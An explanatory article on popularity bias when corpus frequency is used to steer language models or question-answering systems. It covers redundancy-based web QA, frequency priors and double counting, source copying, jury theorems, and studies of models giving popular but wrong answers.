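# Popularity bias when corpus frequency is used to steer language models toward truth

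## Why frequency was taken as a sign of truth

Popularity bias is the tendency of a system that answers questions from text to prefer a more popular answer more strongly than the evidence warrants. It matters for language models because many methods for making them more accurate rely on corpus frequency, which is how often a word, phrase, name or claim occurs in a collection of text (a corpus). Frequency is a reasonable guide for most simple questions of fact. For example, far more web pages give Paris as the capital of France than give Lyon. But relying on frequency also favours falsehoods that many people repeat, and it penalises true claims that few sources state. The second problem is worst in the long tail, the many people, places and facts that each appear only rarely in a corpus.

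### How a language model chooses its words

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The oldest way to get such probabilities is to count. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, and an n-gram model estimates the probability of a token w after a context c as

P(w | c) = cnt(c w) / cnt(c)

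where cnt is the number of times a string occurs in the corpus. Suppose the words "the first American in space was" occur 100 times, with "Alan" next in 90 cases and "John" in 10. The model then gives "Alan" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. These numbers depend on what people wrote and not on who flew.

Today's neural models still reflect how often text appears in their training data, although they don't store counts. Training adjusts their billions of parameters to give a high probability to the token that came next in the training text. When a continuation follows the same context many times, training repeatedly raises its probability, so the model tends to rate it highly. The link to raw counts is loose because the model also generalises across different wordings of the same thing.

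Decoding turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Temperature sampling draws a token at random after sharpening or flattening the probabilities, and nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. In the example above, plain sampling produces "John" one time in ten and greedy decoding never does. So decoding can make a common continuation more common without any change to the model. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) compared text from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 with a corpus of 360 billion tokens. Under greedy decoding, the model's text matched the corpus word for word over longer stretches than human writing did, while nucleus sampling came closest to the human pattern.

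Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before the model predicts its answer. A search component fetches documents relevant to the question, and the system places them in the model's input. The answer then depends on which documents the search ranks highest and on how the model handles contradictions between them.

### What a count counts

A sentence can appear on a page without the page's author believing it. *Scaling Question Answering to the Web* (Kwok, Etzioni and Weld, 2001) describes MULDER, a program that answered questions by searching the web. The paper reports that, for the question of who was the first American in space, Google returned a site labelled "Common Misconceptions in Astronomy" that contained the sentence "John Glenn was the first American in space". The first was actually Alan Shepard.

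Such a page has a different effect on each of the quantities that people loosely call frequency:

- Entity popularity is how well known a person, place or thing is, measured by page views, links or mentions. The page adds a mention of Glenn and so raises his.
- The co-occurrence count is the number of documents or passages in which two names appear together, whatever the text says of them. The page raises the count for "John Glenn" and "first American in space".
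- Claim frequency is how often text asserts a particular statement, as opposed to mentioning or denying it. The page adds nothing to the claim frequency of the myth, because its author is denying it.

A program that searches for a myth's exact wording will count a page in the myth's favour even if the page quotes the myth only to debunk it. Claim frequency, or how often writers assert a claim, is the quantity that bears on truth, but it is hard to measure because a person or program has to work out what the writer of each passage meant. Matching strings is easier, so people usually count strings instead.

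### Answering questions by redundancy

The practice of treating repetition as a sign of correctness developed in web question answering around 2001. The leading systems of the late 1990s, which competed in the annual TREC evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, relied on hand-built knowledge. *An Exploration of the Principles Underlying Redundancy-Based Factoid Question Answering* (Lin, 2007) gives the example of Webclopedia, whose builders analysed 17,384 questions by hand to produce a scheme of 94 question and answer types. Few newcomers could do that much manual work. The web let them avoid it, because most well-known facts appear there many times, in many different wordings.

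MULDER still used a good deal of grammar. It parsed the question, sent about four versions of it to Google, and extracted short snippets from the pages that came back. It then pulled candidate answers from the snippets and scored each by how close it was to the important words of the question. In a final vote, it grouped candidates that shared a word and added up the scores in each group. In Kwok and colleagues' worked example, "Alan B. Shepard" scores 2, "Shepard" scores 1 and "John Glenn" scores 2. The two Shepard entries are grouped for a total of 3, so Shepard wins.

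Kwok and colleagues wrote that the vote was meant to deal with the web's many errors, and that MULDER "assumes the truth will prevail and occur more often". On 200 questions from TREC, they found that MULDER's top answer was correct for 34%, and that removing the vote cut this to 17%. By another measure, the vote mattered less than other parts of the system. They estimated how many words a user would have to read to reach correct answers for 64.5% of the questions. Removing the vote multiplied that number by 2.3, while sending only the original question to Google multiplied it by 3.0 and not extracting answers multiplied it by 3.8.

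AskMSR, built at Microsoft Research, dropped nearly all the grammar and put its weight on the counting. Brill, Lin and colleagues (2001), in *Data-Intensive Question Answering*, described how it worked:

1. The system rewrites the question as fragments of a likely answer. "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" becomes "Abraham Lincoln was born on". Each rewrite carries a weight set by hand, for example 5 for an exact phrase and 1 for a loose search on the separate words.
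2. It sends every rewrite to Google and collects the summaries of up to 100 pages for each.
3. It extracts every sequence of one, two or three words from the part of the summary where the answer should be.
4. It scores each sequence by adding up the weights of the rewrites that retrieved the summaries containing it.
5. It raises or lowers the scores according to the type of answer the question calls for, such as a number after "how many", and joins overlapping fragments into longer answers.

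The fourth step can be written as

score(g) = Σ w(s), summed over all summaries s that contain g

where g is the candidate sequence and w(s) is the weight of the rewrite that found s. A phrase that turns up in three summaries through an exact rewrite of weight 5 scores 15. One that turns up in ten summaries through the loose search scores 10. Search engines of the time usually did the reverse and marked down words that occur in many documents, on the ground that such words distinguish nothing. Brill and colleagues remarked on the reversal themselves.

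AskMSR worked surprisingly well. The follow-up paper by Brill, Dumais and Banko, *An Analysis of the AskMSR Question-Answering System*, reports that a correct answer was among the system's top five for 61% of 500 TREC questions. They also tested a version without linguistic knowledge, which used only the loose search, the counts and the joining of fragments. It scored a third lower than the full system on a measure that gives more credit the higher the first correct answer ranks, yet only one of the comparable entries in that year's TREC had done better. The comparison is rough, since AskMSR drew on the whole web and the entrants on a fixed collection, but the result still strongly suggests that repetition carries information. In *Web Question Answering*, Dumais, Banko and colleagues (2002) also found that accuracy improved greatly as the system analysed more matching passages.

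Calibration, the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right, was weak from the start. Brill and colleagues measured the correlation between the score of AskMSR's first answer and whether a correct answer appeared in its top five. It was 0.363, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and 0.401 when they excluded questions whose answers change with time. These are modest figures for a score that was supposed to summarize agreement across the web, but the score combines counts with rewrite weights and answer types, so this is not a clean test of frequency.

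Counts are also limited by the period their corpus covers, which matters when the answer to a question changes over time. Asked for the governor of Alaska, AskMSR answered Tony Knowles, who held the office in 2001, while the older TREC collection supported Steve Cowper, governor in 1989. Both answers were right for the text they came from.

A third group used counts to check answers instead of finding them. In 2002, Magnini, Negri and colleagues proposed in *Is It the Right Answer* that the number of web documents in which the words of a question and a candidate answer occur together is a clue to whether the answer is valid. This method counts only co-occurrence. One of the fragments they counted toward "the capital of the USA is Washington" gives the name of a tango group, the Capital Tangueros, and its location in the Washington area, but contains no claim about the seat of government.

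Raw co-occurrence has an obvious flaw, which is that a very common word occurs alongside everything. The best of their measures corrects for this:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer)^(2/3)

The numerator is the share of pages matching the question's words that also contain the answer. The denominator grows with how common the answer is across the web, so a common answer needs a higher share to get the same score. Magnini and colleagues tested the method on 2,726 pairs of questions and answers, and it agreed with human judges on 81% of them, compared with 53% for a simple baseline. The method corrects for words that are common everywhere, but not for popular misconceptions, which are false answers that people repeatedly give to a particular question.

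Lin, who had been on the AskMSR team, experimented with a rebuilt version and concluded that much of the success people had credited to the data came from hand-made rules of thumb, and that redundancy-based systems did not match the best knowledge-driven ones. *Web-based Question Answering* (2015) tested AskMSR again with a better search engine and a larger web, and found that careful rewriting of questions was no longer necessary.

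### The assumption of independence

Brill and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting an answer to occur many times. First, if an answer is worded in many ways, at least one wording will probably be simple enough for a program to recognise. "John Wilkes Booth killed Abraham Lincoln" is easy to match to the question "Who killed Abraham Lincoln?", but a passage about an infamous assassin and the bullet he fired is not. Second, a single source may be mistaken, or may contain the wrong answer in a sentence like "John thinks that Andrew Jackson killed Abraham Lincoln", so combining many uncertain guesses gives a more reliable one.

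These two reasons depend on different properties of the corpus. A program can find an easy wording if the pages are phrased in varied ways, even if they all descend from one original. The total is reliable only if the pages are independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes the same mistake no more likely in another.

The case for counting rests on that condition. A factual question usually has one right answer and a great many wrong ones. If twenty people separately look up the birth year of a minor painter, most will get it right, and those who slip will tend to slip to different years. The right year piles up and the wrong years scatter. Even when each source is fairly unreliable, the right answer can come out well ahead, provided that each source is more likely to give it than to give any particular wrong one. (The arithmetic can also run the other way and bury a correct answer.)

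Web pages often break the condition. Writers copy, and twenty pages that take a birth year from the same encyclopedia article provide no more evidence than that one article. AskMSR counted a phrase only once within each summary, which kept a single page from being counted repeatedly, but this rule does not prevent copies of the page on other sites from each being counted. Errors can also coincide without copying. Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth, is probably the more famous of the two astronauts, and people who half remember the story are likely to name him. Their mistakes then coincide because they share a cause, the popularity of the entity.

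The builders of these systems also considered signals other than frequency. Kwok and colleagues thought a later version of MULDER might consider how recent and authoritative a page was. Brill and colleagues suggested finding candidate answers on the noisy web and then looking for support in a small, reliable source such as an encyclopedia. Measuring authority by links, as Google's ranking did, only partly avoids popularity bias, because links are themselves a form of popularity.

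### Popularity bias and amplification

A model that learns from text has this problem even if no one adds explicit frequency counts. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term imitative falsehood for a false answer that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text, for instance that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis. If a developer then uses phrase counts or retrieved documents to steer the model by frequency, the popular answer may become even more common in its outputs. This is called amplification when the popular claim's share of the outputs exceeds its share in a stated baseline.

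Amplification is measured against two baselines that can give opposite results, so a report of amplification is hard to interpret if it omits the baseline. The first baseline is the fraction of relevant assertions in the corpus that make the popular claim. The second is the fraction of answers in which the same model makes the claim without steering. Suppose that 60% of the relevant assertions in a corpus make a claim, that the unsteered model makes it in 80% of its answers, and that the steered model makes it in 70%. The steered model's output then amplifies the claim relative to the corpus but reduces it relative to the unsteered model's output.

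Amplification is also different from popularity bias. If a popular claim is true and well supported, a system that raises its share from 60% to 100% has amplified it and become more accurate. A model that repeats a myth in exactly the proportion found in its corpus has not amplified it, but may still give it far more weight than the evidence justifies. Anyone can measure amplification by comparing shares once they have chosen a baseline, but identifying popularity bias requires a judgement about what the evidence supports.

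Frequency affects a language model's answers at several points. Training raises the probability of common continuations. Some systems then mix count-based probabilities into the next-token prediction, and an interpolation weight λ sets the fraction that comes from the counts. Others check a finished claim against a corpus and use the result as a frequency prior, a weight that raises an answer's score when the answer or its parts are common. In RAG, the search component may rank popular documents and well-known entities first, and the model may then favor the answer that appears in most of the retrieved passages.

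## When weighting by frequency helps and when it overturns a correct answer

Suppose a language model gives the true answer to a question a probability of 0.6 and the only competing answer, which is false, 0.4. It answers correctly under greedy decoding. In the corpus that a developer uses to steer the model, 100 pages state the true answer and 400 state the false one. The way the developer combines these numbers determines whether a frequency prior overturns the correct answer.

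### Two ways to combine a model with counts

Linear mixing averages the model's probability with the claim's share of the corpus:

P(claim) = (1 − λ) × p + λ × q

Here p is the model's probability, q is the fraction of the pages that state the claim, and λ is the interpolation weight. The true claim has p = 0.6 and appears on 100 of the 500 pages, so q = 0.2 and the mixed probability is 0.6 − 0.4λ. The two claims tie at 0.5 when λ = 0.25, and any larger weight puts the false claim ahead. Some systems use this kind of average for single tokens. kNN-LM, for example, blends a model's predictions with the tokens that followed similar passages in a stored text.

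The other common form multiplies the model's probability by the frequency raised to a power:

score(claim) = p × f^α

where f is the number of pages and α sets how strongly they count. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores turns them back into probabilities. The effect is easiest to see in the odds, meaning the true claim's score divided by the false claim's:

odds = (0.6 / 0.4) × (100 / 400)^α = 1.5 / 4^α

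The claims tie when 4^α = 1.5, so α = ln 1.5 / ln 4, or about 0.29. At α = 1, the odds for the true claim are 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

| Weight (λ or α) | True claim, linear mixing | True claim, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 43% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% |

The similar columns are a little misleading, because the methods behave very differently when the counts are lopsided. Under linear mixing, the counts have limited influence because no claim can have more than 100% of the pages. If the model favors the true claim 0.6 to 0.4, no corpus can reverse the answer when λ is below one sixth. Multiplication sets no such limit, so even at α = 0.1 the false claim wins once it is about 58 times as common as the true one. A true claim that appears nowhere in the corpus gets a score of zero, whatever probability the model gave it. Adding a small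 constant to every count avoids the zero but still leaves rarely mentioned facts at a large disadvantage.

The same formulas can also correct a mistake. If the model had given the true claim a probability of 0.4 and 400 pages had stated it, the prior would correct the model once λ exceeded 0.25 or α exceeded 0.29. The formulas don't depend on which claim is true. With two candidates, a frequency prior can change the final answer only when the model's top choice differs from the more frequent claim in the corpus, so its usefulness depends on which of the two is right more often in those cases.

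### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule justifies multiplying by frequency only if the counts are new evidence. Under this rule, the standard way to update a probability, you multiply the existing odds by a number that expresses how strongly the new evidence favours one side. A language model has already learned from a large body of text, often the same text that supplies the counts, so its 0.6 already reflects how common the claims are.

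Suppose that the model's odds are the product of the frequency ratio and everything else it has learned about the question. The frequency ratio is 1/4 and the odds are 1.5, so everything else must favour the true claim by 6 to 1. The model's odds therefore already include the factor of 1/4 for frequency. Setting α = 1 applies that factor again and lowers the odds to 6 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.375. If frequency should count once at full strength, the correct probability was the model's original 60%.

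Nobody can observe such a decomposition directly in a real model, but there is evidence that models track the mix of claims in their training text. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), four models fine-tuned on contradictory facts split their probability almost evenly between the two versions, averaging 0.43 and 0.41 for one model and 0.36 and 0.37 for another. Without a contradiction, the same models gave the learned fact a probability of 0.60 to 0.66.

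Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and much of the shortfall came from the false solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. So models don't always reproduce the proportions in their training data, and they also somewhat favored the correct solution over one other consistent rule that Krestnikov tried. But a popular misconception is more like a consistent rule than a random error, and the models came close to matching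 the frequencies when the errors were consistent.

Double counting matters less when the corpus holds text the model was not trained on, or facts too rare for the model to have learned well. AskMSR, a web system from 2001, could not double count this way because it had no trained model whose outputs already reflected the counts.

### When 400 pages come from five sources

Comparing 100 pages with 400 treats each page as independent evidence. Suppose the 400 pages with the false claim all derive from 5 originals, while the 100 with the true claim derive from 20. If copying adds no evidence, the relevant count is 20 to 5 in favour of the true claim. Linear mixing then gives the true claim a probability of 0.6 + 0.2λ, which is never below 0.6. Multiplication at α = 1 gives it odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6, or a probability of 86%, compared with 27% using the raw page counts.

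This reversal is more fragile than it looks, because some people who copy a claim also check it. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, modelled a copier as a source that copies any given value with probability c and supplies it independently otherwise. A page that copies from one original then adds 1 − c of a vote. In the example, the votes become

- false claim: 5 + 395 × (1 − c)
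- true claim: 20 + 80 × (1 − c)

With c = 0.8, the starting value in Dong and colleagues' experiments, the false claim leads again, 84 to 36. The true claim leads only if fewer than about one copy in 21 reflects independent knowledge. That is plausible for sites that republish text automatically, but much less so for newspapers that call someone before they print.

Copying matters in real data. Dong and colleagues took the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer-science books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. The most common list was right for 71%. Estimating which shops had copied from which, and discounting the copies, raised this to 83%. A vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for 58%, so being widely copied was not a sign of reliability.

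### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority can be trusted. In the modern form of his jury theorem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters choose independently between two alternatives, one of them correct, and each voter has the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

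With p = 0.6, a majority vote among 3 voters is right about 65% of the time, among 11 about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. With p = 0.4, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and with 101 voters it is almost always wrong.

When there are more than two possible answers, errors can scatter, as with the painter's birth year, and Dong and colleagues give the condition for a vote to work. If independent sources err with probability ε and spread their errors evenly over n false values, the most common value is the likeliest to be true whenever

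1 − ε > ε / n

If errors are spread evenly across nine false values, the vote can still pick the truth when sources are wrong 80% of the time, because the truth gets 20% of the votes on average and each false value gets only about 9%. But errors aren't spread evenly when people share a misconception. If half of all errors fall on one popular wrong answer, that answer gets 40% of the votes, twice as many as the truth.

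When voters' errors are correlated, each extra voter adds less accuracy. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) gives the extreme case in which everyone votes alike, so the majority is no more likely to be right than a single voter. It also describes a milder case, in which each question sets a common level of accuracy for all voters, anywhere from 10% to 100% with equal chance, and the voters are otherwise independent. The average voter is then right 55% of the time. The majority of a large group is right only on questions where the common level is above one half, which is 56% of them, so adding a million voters raises accuracy by about one percentage point.

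Errors can coincide without any copying, as with John Glenn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence and shared ways of thinking among the causes. Considering only cases where all the shared causes are the same restores independence mathematically, but some of those cases are misleading, meaning that each person is more likely to be wrong than right. In a misleading case, adding more people makes a wrong majority more likely. A question with a popular misconception is very likely a misleading case.

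The dependence is also hard to summarize in a single correction factor. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts Kaniovski's result that groups of voters with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies, depending on how subsets of three or more voters behave.

Repeated answers from a single model are correlated votes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three more answers to each. One model got nine questions wrong, and on four of those all three extra answers repeated the mistake. The same happened on two of the other model's eight errors. These numbers are small, but such unanimous support for a particular wrong answer should have been rare if the extra answers had been independent.

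### How a 70% share becomes 100%

Decoding alone can amplify a popular claim, as the Shepard example showed. Suppose that 70% of the relevant assertions in a corpus make some claim, and that a model has learned this proportion exactly. Plain sampling then produces the claim in about 70% of answers, and greedy decoding in 100%. Temperature sampling falls in between: at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them, the claim's share is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. (This treats each whole claim as one choice. Real models choose token by token, and different wordings of a claim can split its probability.)

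Choosing the most likely claim is sensible for someone who wants one answer. If claims with 70% support are true 70% of the time, always choosing them gives the right answer 70% of the time, while sampling gives it only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But the minority claim then never appears in the output, so when the popular claim is false, every reader gets a false answer, whereas sampling would have given 30% of them the true one.

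With greedy decoding, a small change in the frequency weight can also reverse the output. In the running example, raising λ from 0.24 to 0.26 lowers the true claim's probability only from 0.504 to 0.496, but the output changes from always true to always false.

### How often is the commoner claim true?

Frequency can be a good guide to the truth. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) tested it on data that people had reason to get right, taken from 55 websites with stock data and 38 with flight data. The most common value was correct for 90.8% of the stock items and 86.4% of the flight items. The average site was correct for 86% and 80%, so voting beat the typical source, but it didn't beat the best ones. Google Finance scored 94% on the stock items it covered, and Orbitz scored 98% on flights. The answer key for stocks was itself a vote among five well-known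 financial sites, which probably raises the majority's score somewhat. The key for flights came from the airlines' own websites.

For stock data, the most common value was more reliable when more sites agreed on it. It was right 98% of the time when more than half of the sites gave it, but only 43% of the time when about a tenth did. For flights, the most common value was right only half the time when 50% to 60% of the sites gave it. Li and colleagues traced this to sites that copied wrong values from one another. Keeping one site from each group of copiers raised overall accuracy for flights from 86.4% to 92.7%.

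For general knowledge, multiple-choice questions are a more relevant test than stock prices or departure gates, which are far from what people ask language models. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) tests whether the correct option tends to be the more common one, both on university exams in biopsychology and immunopharmacology and on SciQ, a public set of science questions.

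They estimated each option's prevalence by searching for related passages instead of counting words. For each question, they joined the options into one search query, such as "Paris Tallinn Antananarivo", and left out the question. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings, then found the five closest passages in Wikipedia. They assigned each passage to the option it most resembled and treated the option with the most passages as the most prevalent. The table shows how often that option was correct, first without the question in the search and then with it.

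| Question set | Chance | Options only | Question included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology, 3 options | 33.3% | 34.2% | 53.6% |
| Biopsychology, 4 options | 25.0% | 30.9% | 48.2% |
| Immunopharmacology | 25.0% | 27.4% | 38.2% |
| SciQ | 25.0% | 34.0% | 68.7% |

So a program could score up to 9 percentage points above guessing by choosing the most prevalent option, without ever seeing the questions. The larger gains in the last column are less surprising, because searching with the question favors passages about its answer. Those gains reflect co-occurrence more than popularity.

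The advantage did not appear consistently in BEIR, a larger and more varied collection of passages. It also depended on who wrote the wrong options. When Zotos and colleagues had language models write new wrong options for SciQ, the correct option was the most prevalent 39.0% of the time with those from one Qwen model, but only 19.4% of the time with those from GPT-OSS-120B, which is below chance. The facts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how common the wrong options were, which the test writer chooses.

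### Diagnosis by counting

Counts can do far better when they connect an answer to the details of a question. Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, took 719 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, that describe a patient and ask for the most likely of five diagnoses. GPT-4o extracted five clinical concepts from each description, such as "double vision" or "drooping eyelid", without choosing a diagnosis. A program then looked up how often each candidate diagnosis d occurred in a corpus, C(d), and how often it occurred within 1,000 tokens of each concept x, C(d, x). Leaving out a small constant that avoids zeros, it scored each diagnosis as

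score(d) = Σ log C(d, x) − (k − 1) × log C(d)

where the sum runs over the k concepts that the patient has. This is naive Bayes, a method that multiplies the commonness of a diagnosis by the estimated probability of each symptom given that diagnosis, as if the symptoms were unrelated to each other. With five symptoms, the formula subtracts the log of the diagnosis's own frequency four times. A famous disease therefore gets no automatic advantage. It has to appear near the patient's symptoms often enough to make up for appearing everywhere else. That makes the method quite different from multiplying by f^α, and much safer against mere fame.

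Jia and colleagues compared these scores with models trained on the same or similar text:

| Corpus and model | Counts alone | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma, OLMo 7B Instruct | 46.7% | 44.1% | 47.3% |
| RedPajama, LLaMA 65B | 44.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The hybrid kept the model's answer if it was among the three highest-scoring diagnoses and otherwise used the highest-scoring one. Its gain was statistically significant for LLaMA but not for OLMo. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so the result doesn't show that counting can match a current system.

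OLMo and the counts from its training corpus were both right on 24.8% of the questions, compared with about 20.6% expected from two unrelated methods with the same accuracies. The overlap would have been much larger if OLMo's answers simply reflected the counts. The model evidently had not absorbed everything in the counts, so using them to weight its answers would not be entirely double counting. The counts were right and OLMo wrong on 21.9% of all questions, and the reverse was true on 19.3%, so neither was much more reliable when they disagreed. A prior strong enough to overrule OLMo every time would have fixed slightly more answers than it broke.

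The counting method was overconfident. When its scores were converted to probabilities, the top diagnosis received more than 0.99 on 27.4% of the questions, but only 59.4% of those answers were right. Naive Bayes is prone to this because it counts overlapping findings as separate evidence. For example, it counts muscle weakness and difficulty climbing stairs as two facts about a patient, though they are largely the same one.

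### Why benchmarks hide the cost

If a benchmark's correct answers tend to be the common ones, a frequency prior will raise the score whether or not it helps with harder cases. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the true answer is the more common one in 900, and a misconception is more common in the other 100.

| | Without prior | With prior |
|---|---|---|
| True answer commoner (900) | 720 correct | 810 correct |
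| Misconception commoner (100) | 60 correct | 20 correct |
| Total | 78% | 83% |

Overall accuracy rises by five points, while accuracy on the misconceptions drops from 60% to 20%. With gains and losses of this size, the prior improves overall accuracy as long as the true answer is the more common one in more than 80% of the questions. A developer who chooses λ or α by maximizing overall accuracy on such a test will pick a weight that suits the 900 questions, and will notice the drop on the other 100 only by scoring them separately.

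## Popular wrong answers in models that are not steered

The effect of a frequency prior depends on the errors a model makes without steering. If those errors already tend to be popular answers, the prior leaves them in place and adds more of the same kind.

Early work on frequency and factual recall studied when models answer correctly. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that a model's accuracy on a question rises with the number of relevant documents in its training text. This explains which questions a model is likely to miss, but not which wrong answers it gives. If asked who directed an obscure film that rarely appears in its training text, a model could name a famous director, another obscure one, or the film's producer.

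### Films, songs and basketball players

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied models' wrong answers in *Popular but Wrong*. They asked six models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. One model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the others were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so all six are weak by current standards. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of languages in which it has a Wikipedia page. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's subject and an answer.

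About 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right one, depending on the subject. For the other five models, the range was 44% to 79%. A director picked at random from the same set of films would also be more popular than the right one somewhat more than half the time, because models tend to miss the questions with obscure answers. A figure of 40% or 50% is therefore not evidence that a model favors popular names.

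The results differ sharply by subject:

| | Films | Songs | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's accuracy | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Median popularity of the right answer, where ChatGPT was wrong | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct answers as a share of ChatGPT's wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |
| Other models: wrong answer more popular than the right one | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
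| Other models: wrong answer co-occurs more with the subject | 5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |

For films, ChatGPT's typical wrong answer was much more obscure than the real director, which contradicts the paper's general claim that wrong answers tend to be more popular. For songs, the difference in popularity was small. ChatGPT leaned strongly toward popular answers only for birthplaces, where it repeatedly gave the same few cities.

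Even that lean toward well-known cities may be partly sensible, because they tend to be large, and large cities produce more basketball players. Someone who has no idea where a player comes from will be right most often by naming a big city. Telling such guessing from popularity bias would require comparing how often ChatGPT names each city with how many of the players come from there. A clearer fault is that ChatGPT presented these guesses as answers. It gave the words of its birthplace answers an average probability of 79%, although only 35% of the answers were right.

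On films, the open models' wrong answer was more popular than the right one about half the time, but it appeared with the film in more articles than the right answer did only 5% to 10% of the time (last row of the table). A prior based on the director's fame would therefore have supported the model's mistake far more often than one based on co-occurrence.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Wrong answers do more harm when models give them high probabilities. Ni and colleagues measured a model's confidence in an answer as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Confidence in wrong answers averaged 0.765 across models and subjects. They then tested whether this confidence rises with popularity, using a rank correlation that holds their other popularity measures fixed. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

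Models tend to be more confident in a wrong answer that often appears near the question's subject, at least for films and songs. For ChatGPT, the correlation between confidence and this co-occurrence was 0.50 on films and 0.66 on songs, but only 0.04 on birthplaces. For the other models, it was 0.18 to 0.27 on films and 0.14 to 0.46 on songs. The answer's popularity was less consistently related to confidence. The correlation was slightly negative for ChatGPT on all three topics, but 0.19 to 0.31 for the other models on films. Larger models were no less influenced by co-occurrence. In the Qwen2.5 family, its correlation with confidence on films was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23 for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

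Part of this may come from how Ni and colleagues measured confidence. Names usually span several tokens, and once a model has produced "Christopher", "Nolan" is easy to predict because it completes a famous director's name. Averaging over the tokens gives a familiar name a high score even if the model was unsure which person to name. The study is also correlational, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. They then used the same popularity measures to correct the confidence scores.

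### Multiple-choice questions with popular wrong options

Changing the popularity of the wrong options while keeping the question fixed can bring an experiment closer to showing cause and effect. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, using a benchmark called PopMCQ. They had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each of 12,210 questions from four existing sets, scored every answer by its Wikipedia page views, and assembled six four-option versions of each question. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and the average accuracy of 22 open models over all four sets.

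| Version | Wrong options | Llama-3-8B | 22 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 44.9% | 42.5% |
| Popular Trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 45.5% | 43.8% |
| Gradient | One of high, one of medium and one of lower popularity, all above the right answer | 43.1% | 42.4% |
| Direct Contest | The most popular one and two of medium popularity | 40.3% | 40.1% |
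| Reverse Control | Three less popular than the right answer | 44.9% | 43.3% |
| None of the Above | The most popular one and the two least popular; "None of the above" is correct | 23.2% | 14.5% |

These models' average accuracy was 1.3 points higher on Popular Trap than with random options, whereas a strong preference for popular names should have lowered it. Abdallah and colleagues explain that a world-famous name with no connection to the question can be easier to rule out than an obscure but fitting one. Direct Contest lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on average, but it has fewer very popular options than Popular Trap.

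The paper nevertheless reports a severe bias, mostly based on figures that follow from the design. Under Popular Trap, every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so even a random error counts as a popular error. According to the abstract, models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time. That figure matches the result for one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which was wrong on 69% of the MuSiQue questions. Random guessing would choose a more popular wrong option on 75% of them. It would also give a strongly negative correlation between being right and choosing a popular option, because the right option is always the least popular, so the reported correlation of −0.89 also follows from the design.

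Two further tests were meant to show that popular options mislead models that have the relevant knowledge. In one, five models first answered the MuSiQue questions without seeing any options. They then chose the right option under Popular Trap for 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. That is surprisingly low, but it doesn't show that popularity was responsible, because there is no comparison with their accuracy on the same questions with random options. The switch to multiple choice may also have caused errors.

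In the other test, accuracy was almost the same under Popular Trap and Reverse Control, which suggests that popular options did not cause more errors overall. Although 29% of the errors under Popular Trap were on questions that the same model answered correctly under Reverse Control, the opposite must have happened about as often. Averaged over the four question sets, 16.4% of answers were wrong under Popular Trap and right under Reverse Control, and the reported accuracies imply that the opposite was true of 16.9%.

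Reverse Control is also weaker than its name suggests, because Abdallah and colleagues used the Baseline version of a question when GPT-4o's list had too few options less popular than the right answer. Many of the right answers are obscure, so this probably happened often. If the right answer had always been the most popular option, being right should have correlated strongly and positively with choosing a popular option, but for DeepSeek-V2-Lite the correlation was only 0.19.

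### How errors spread among the wrong options

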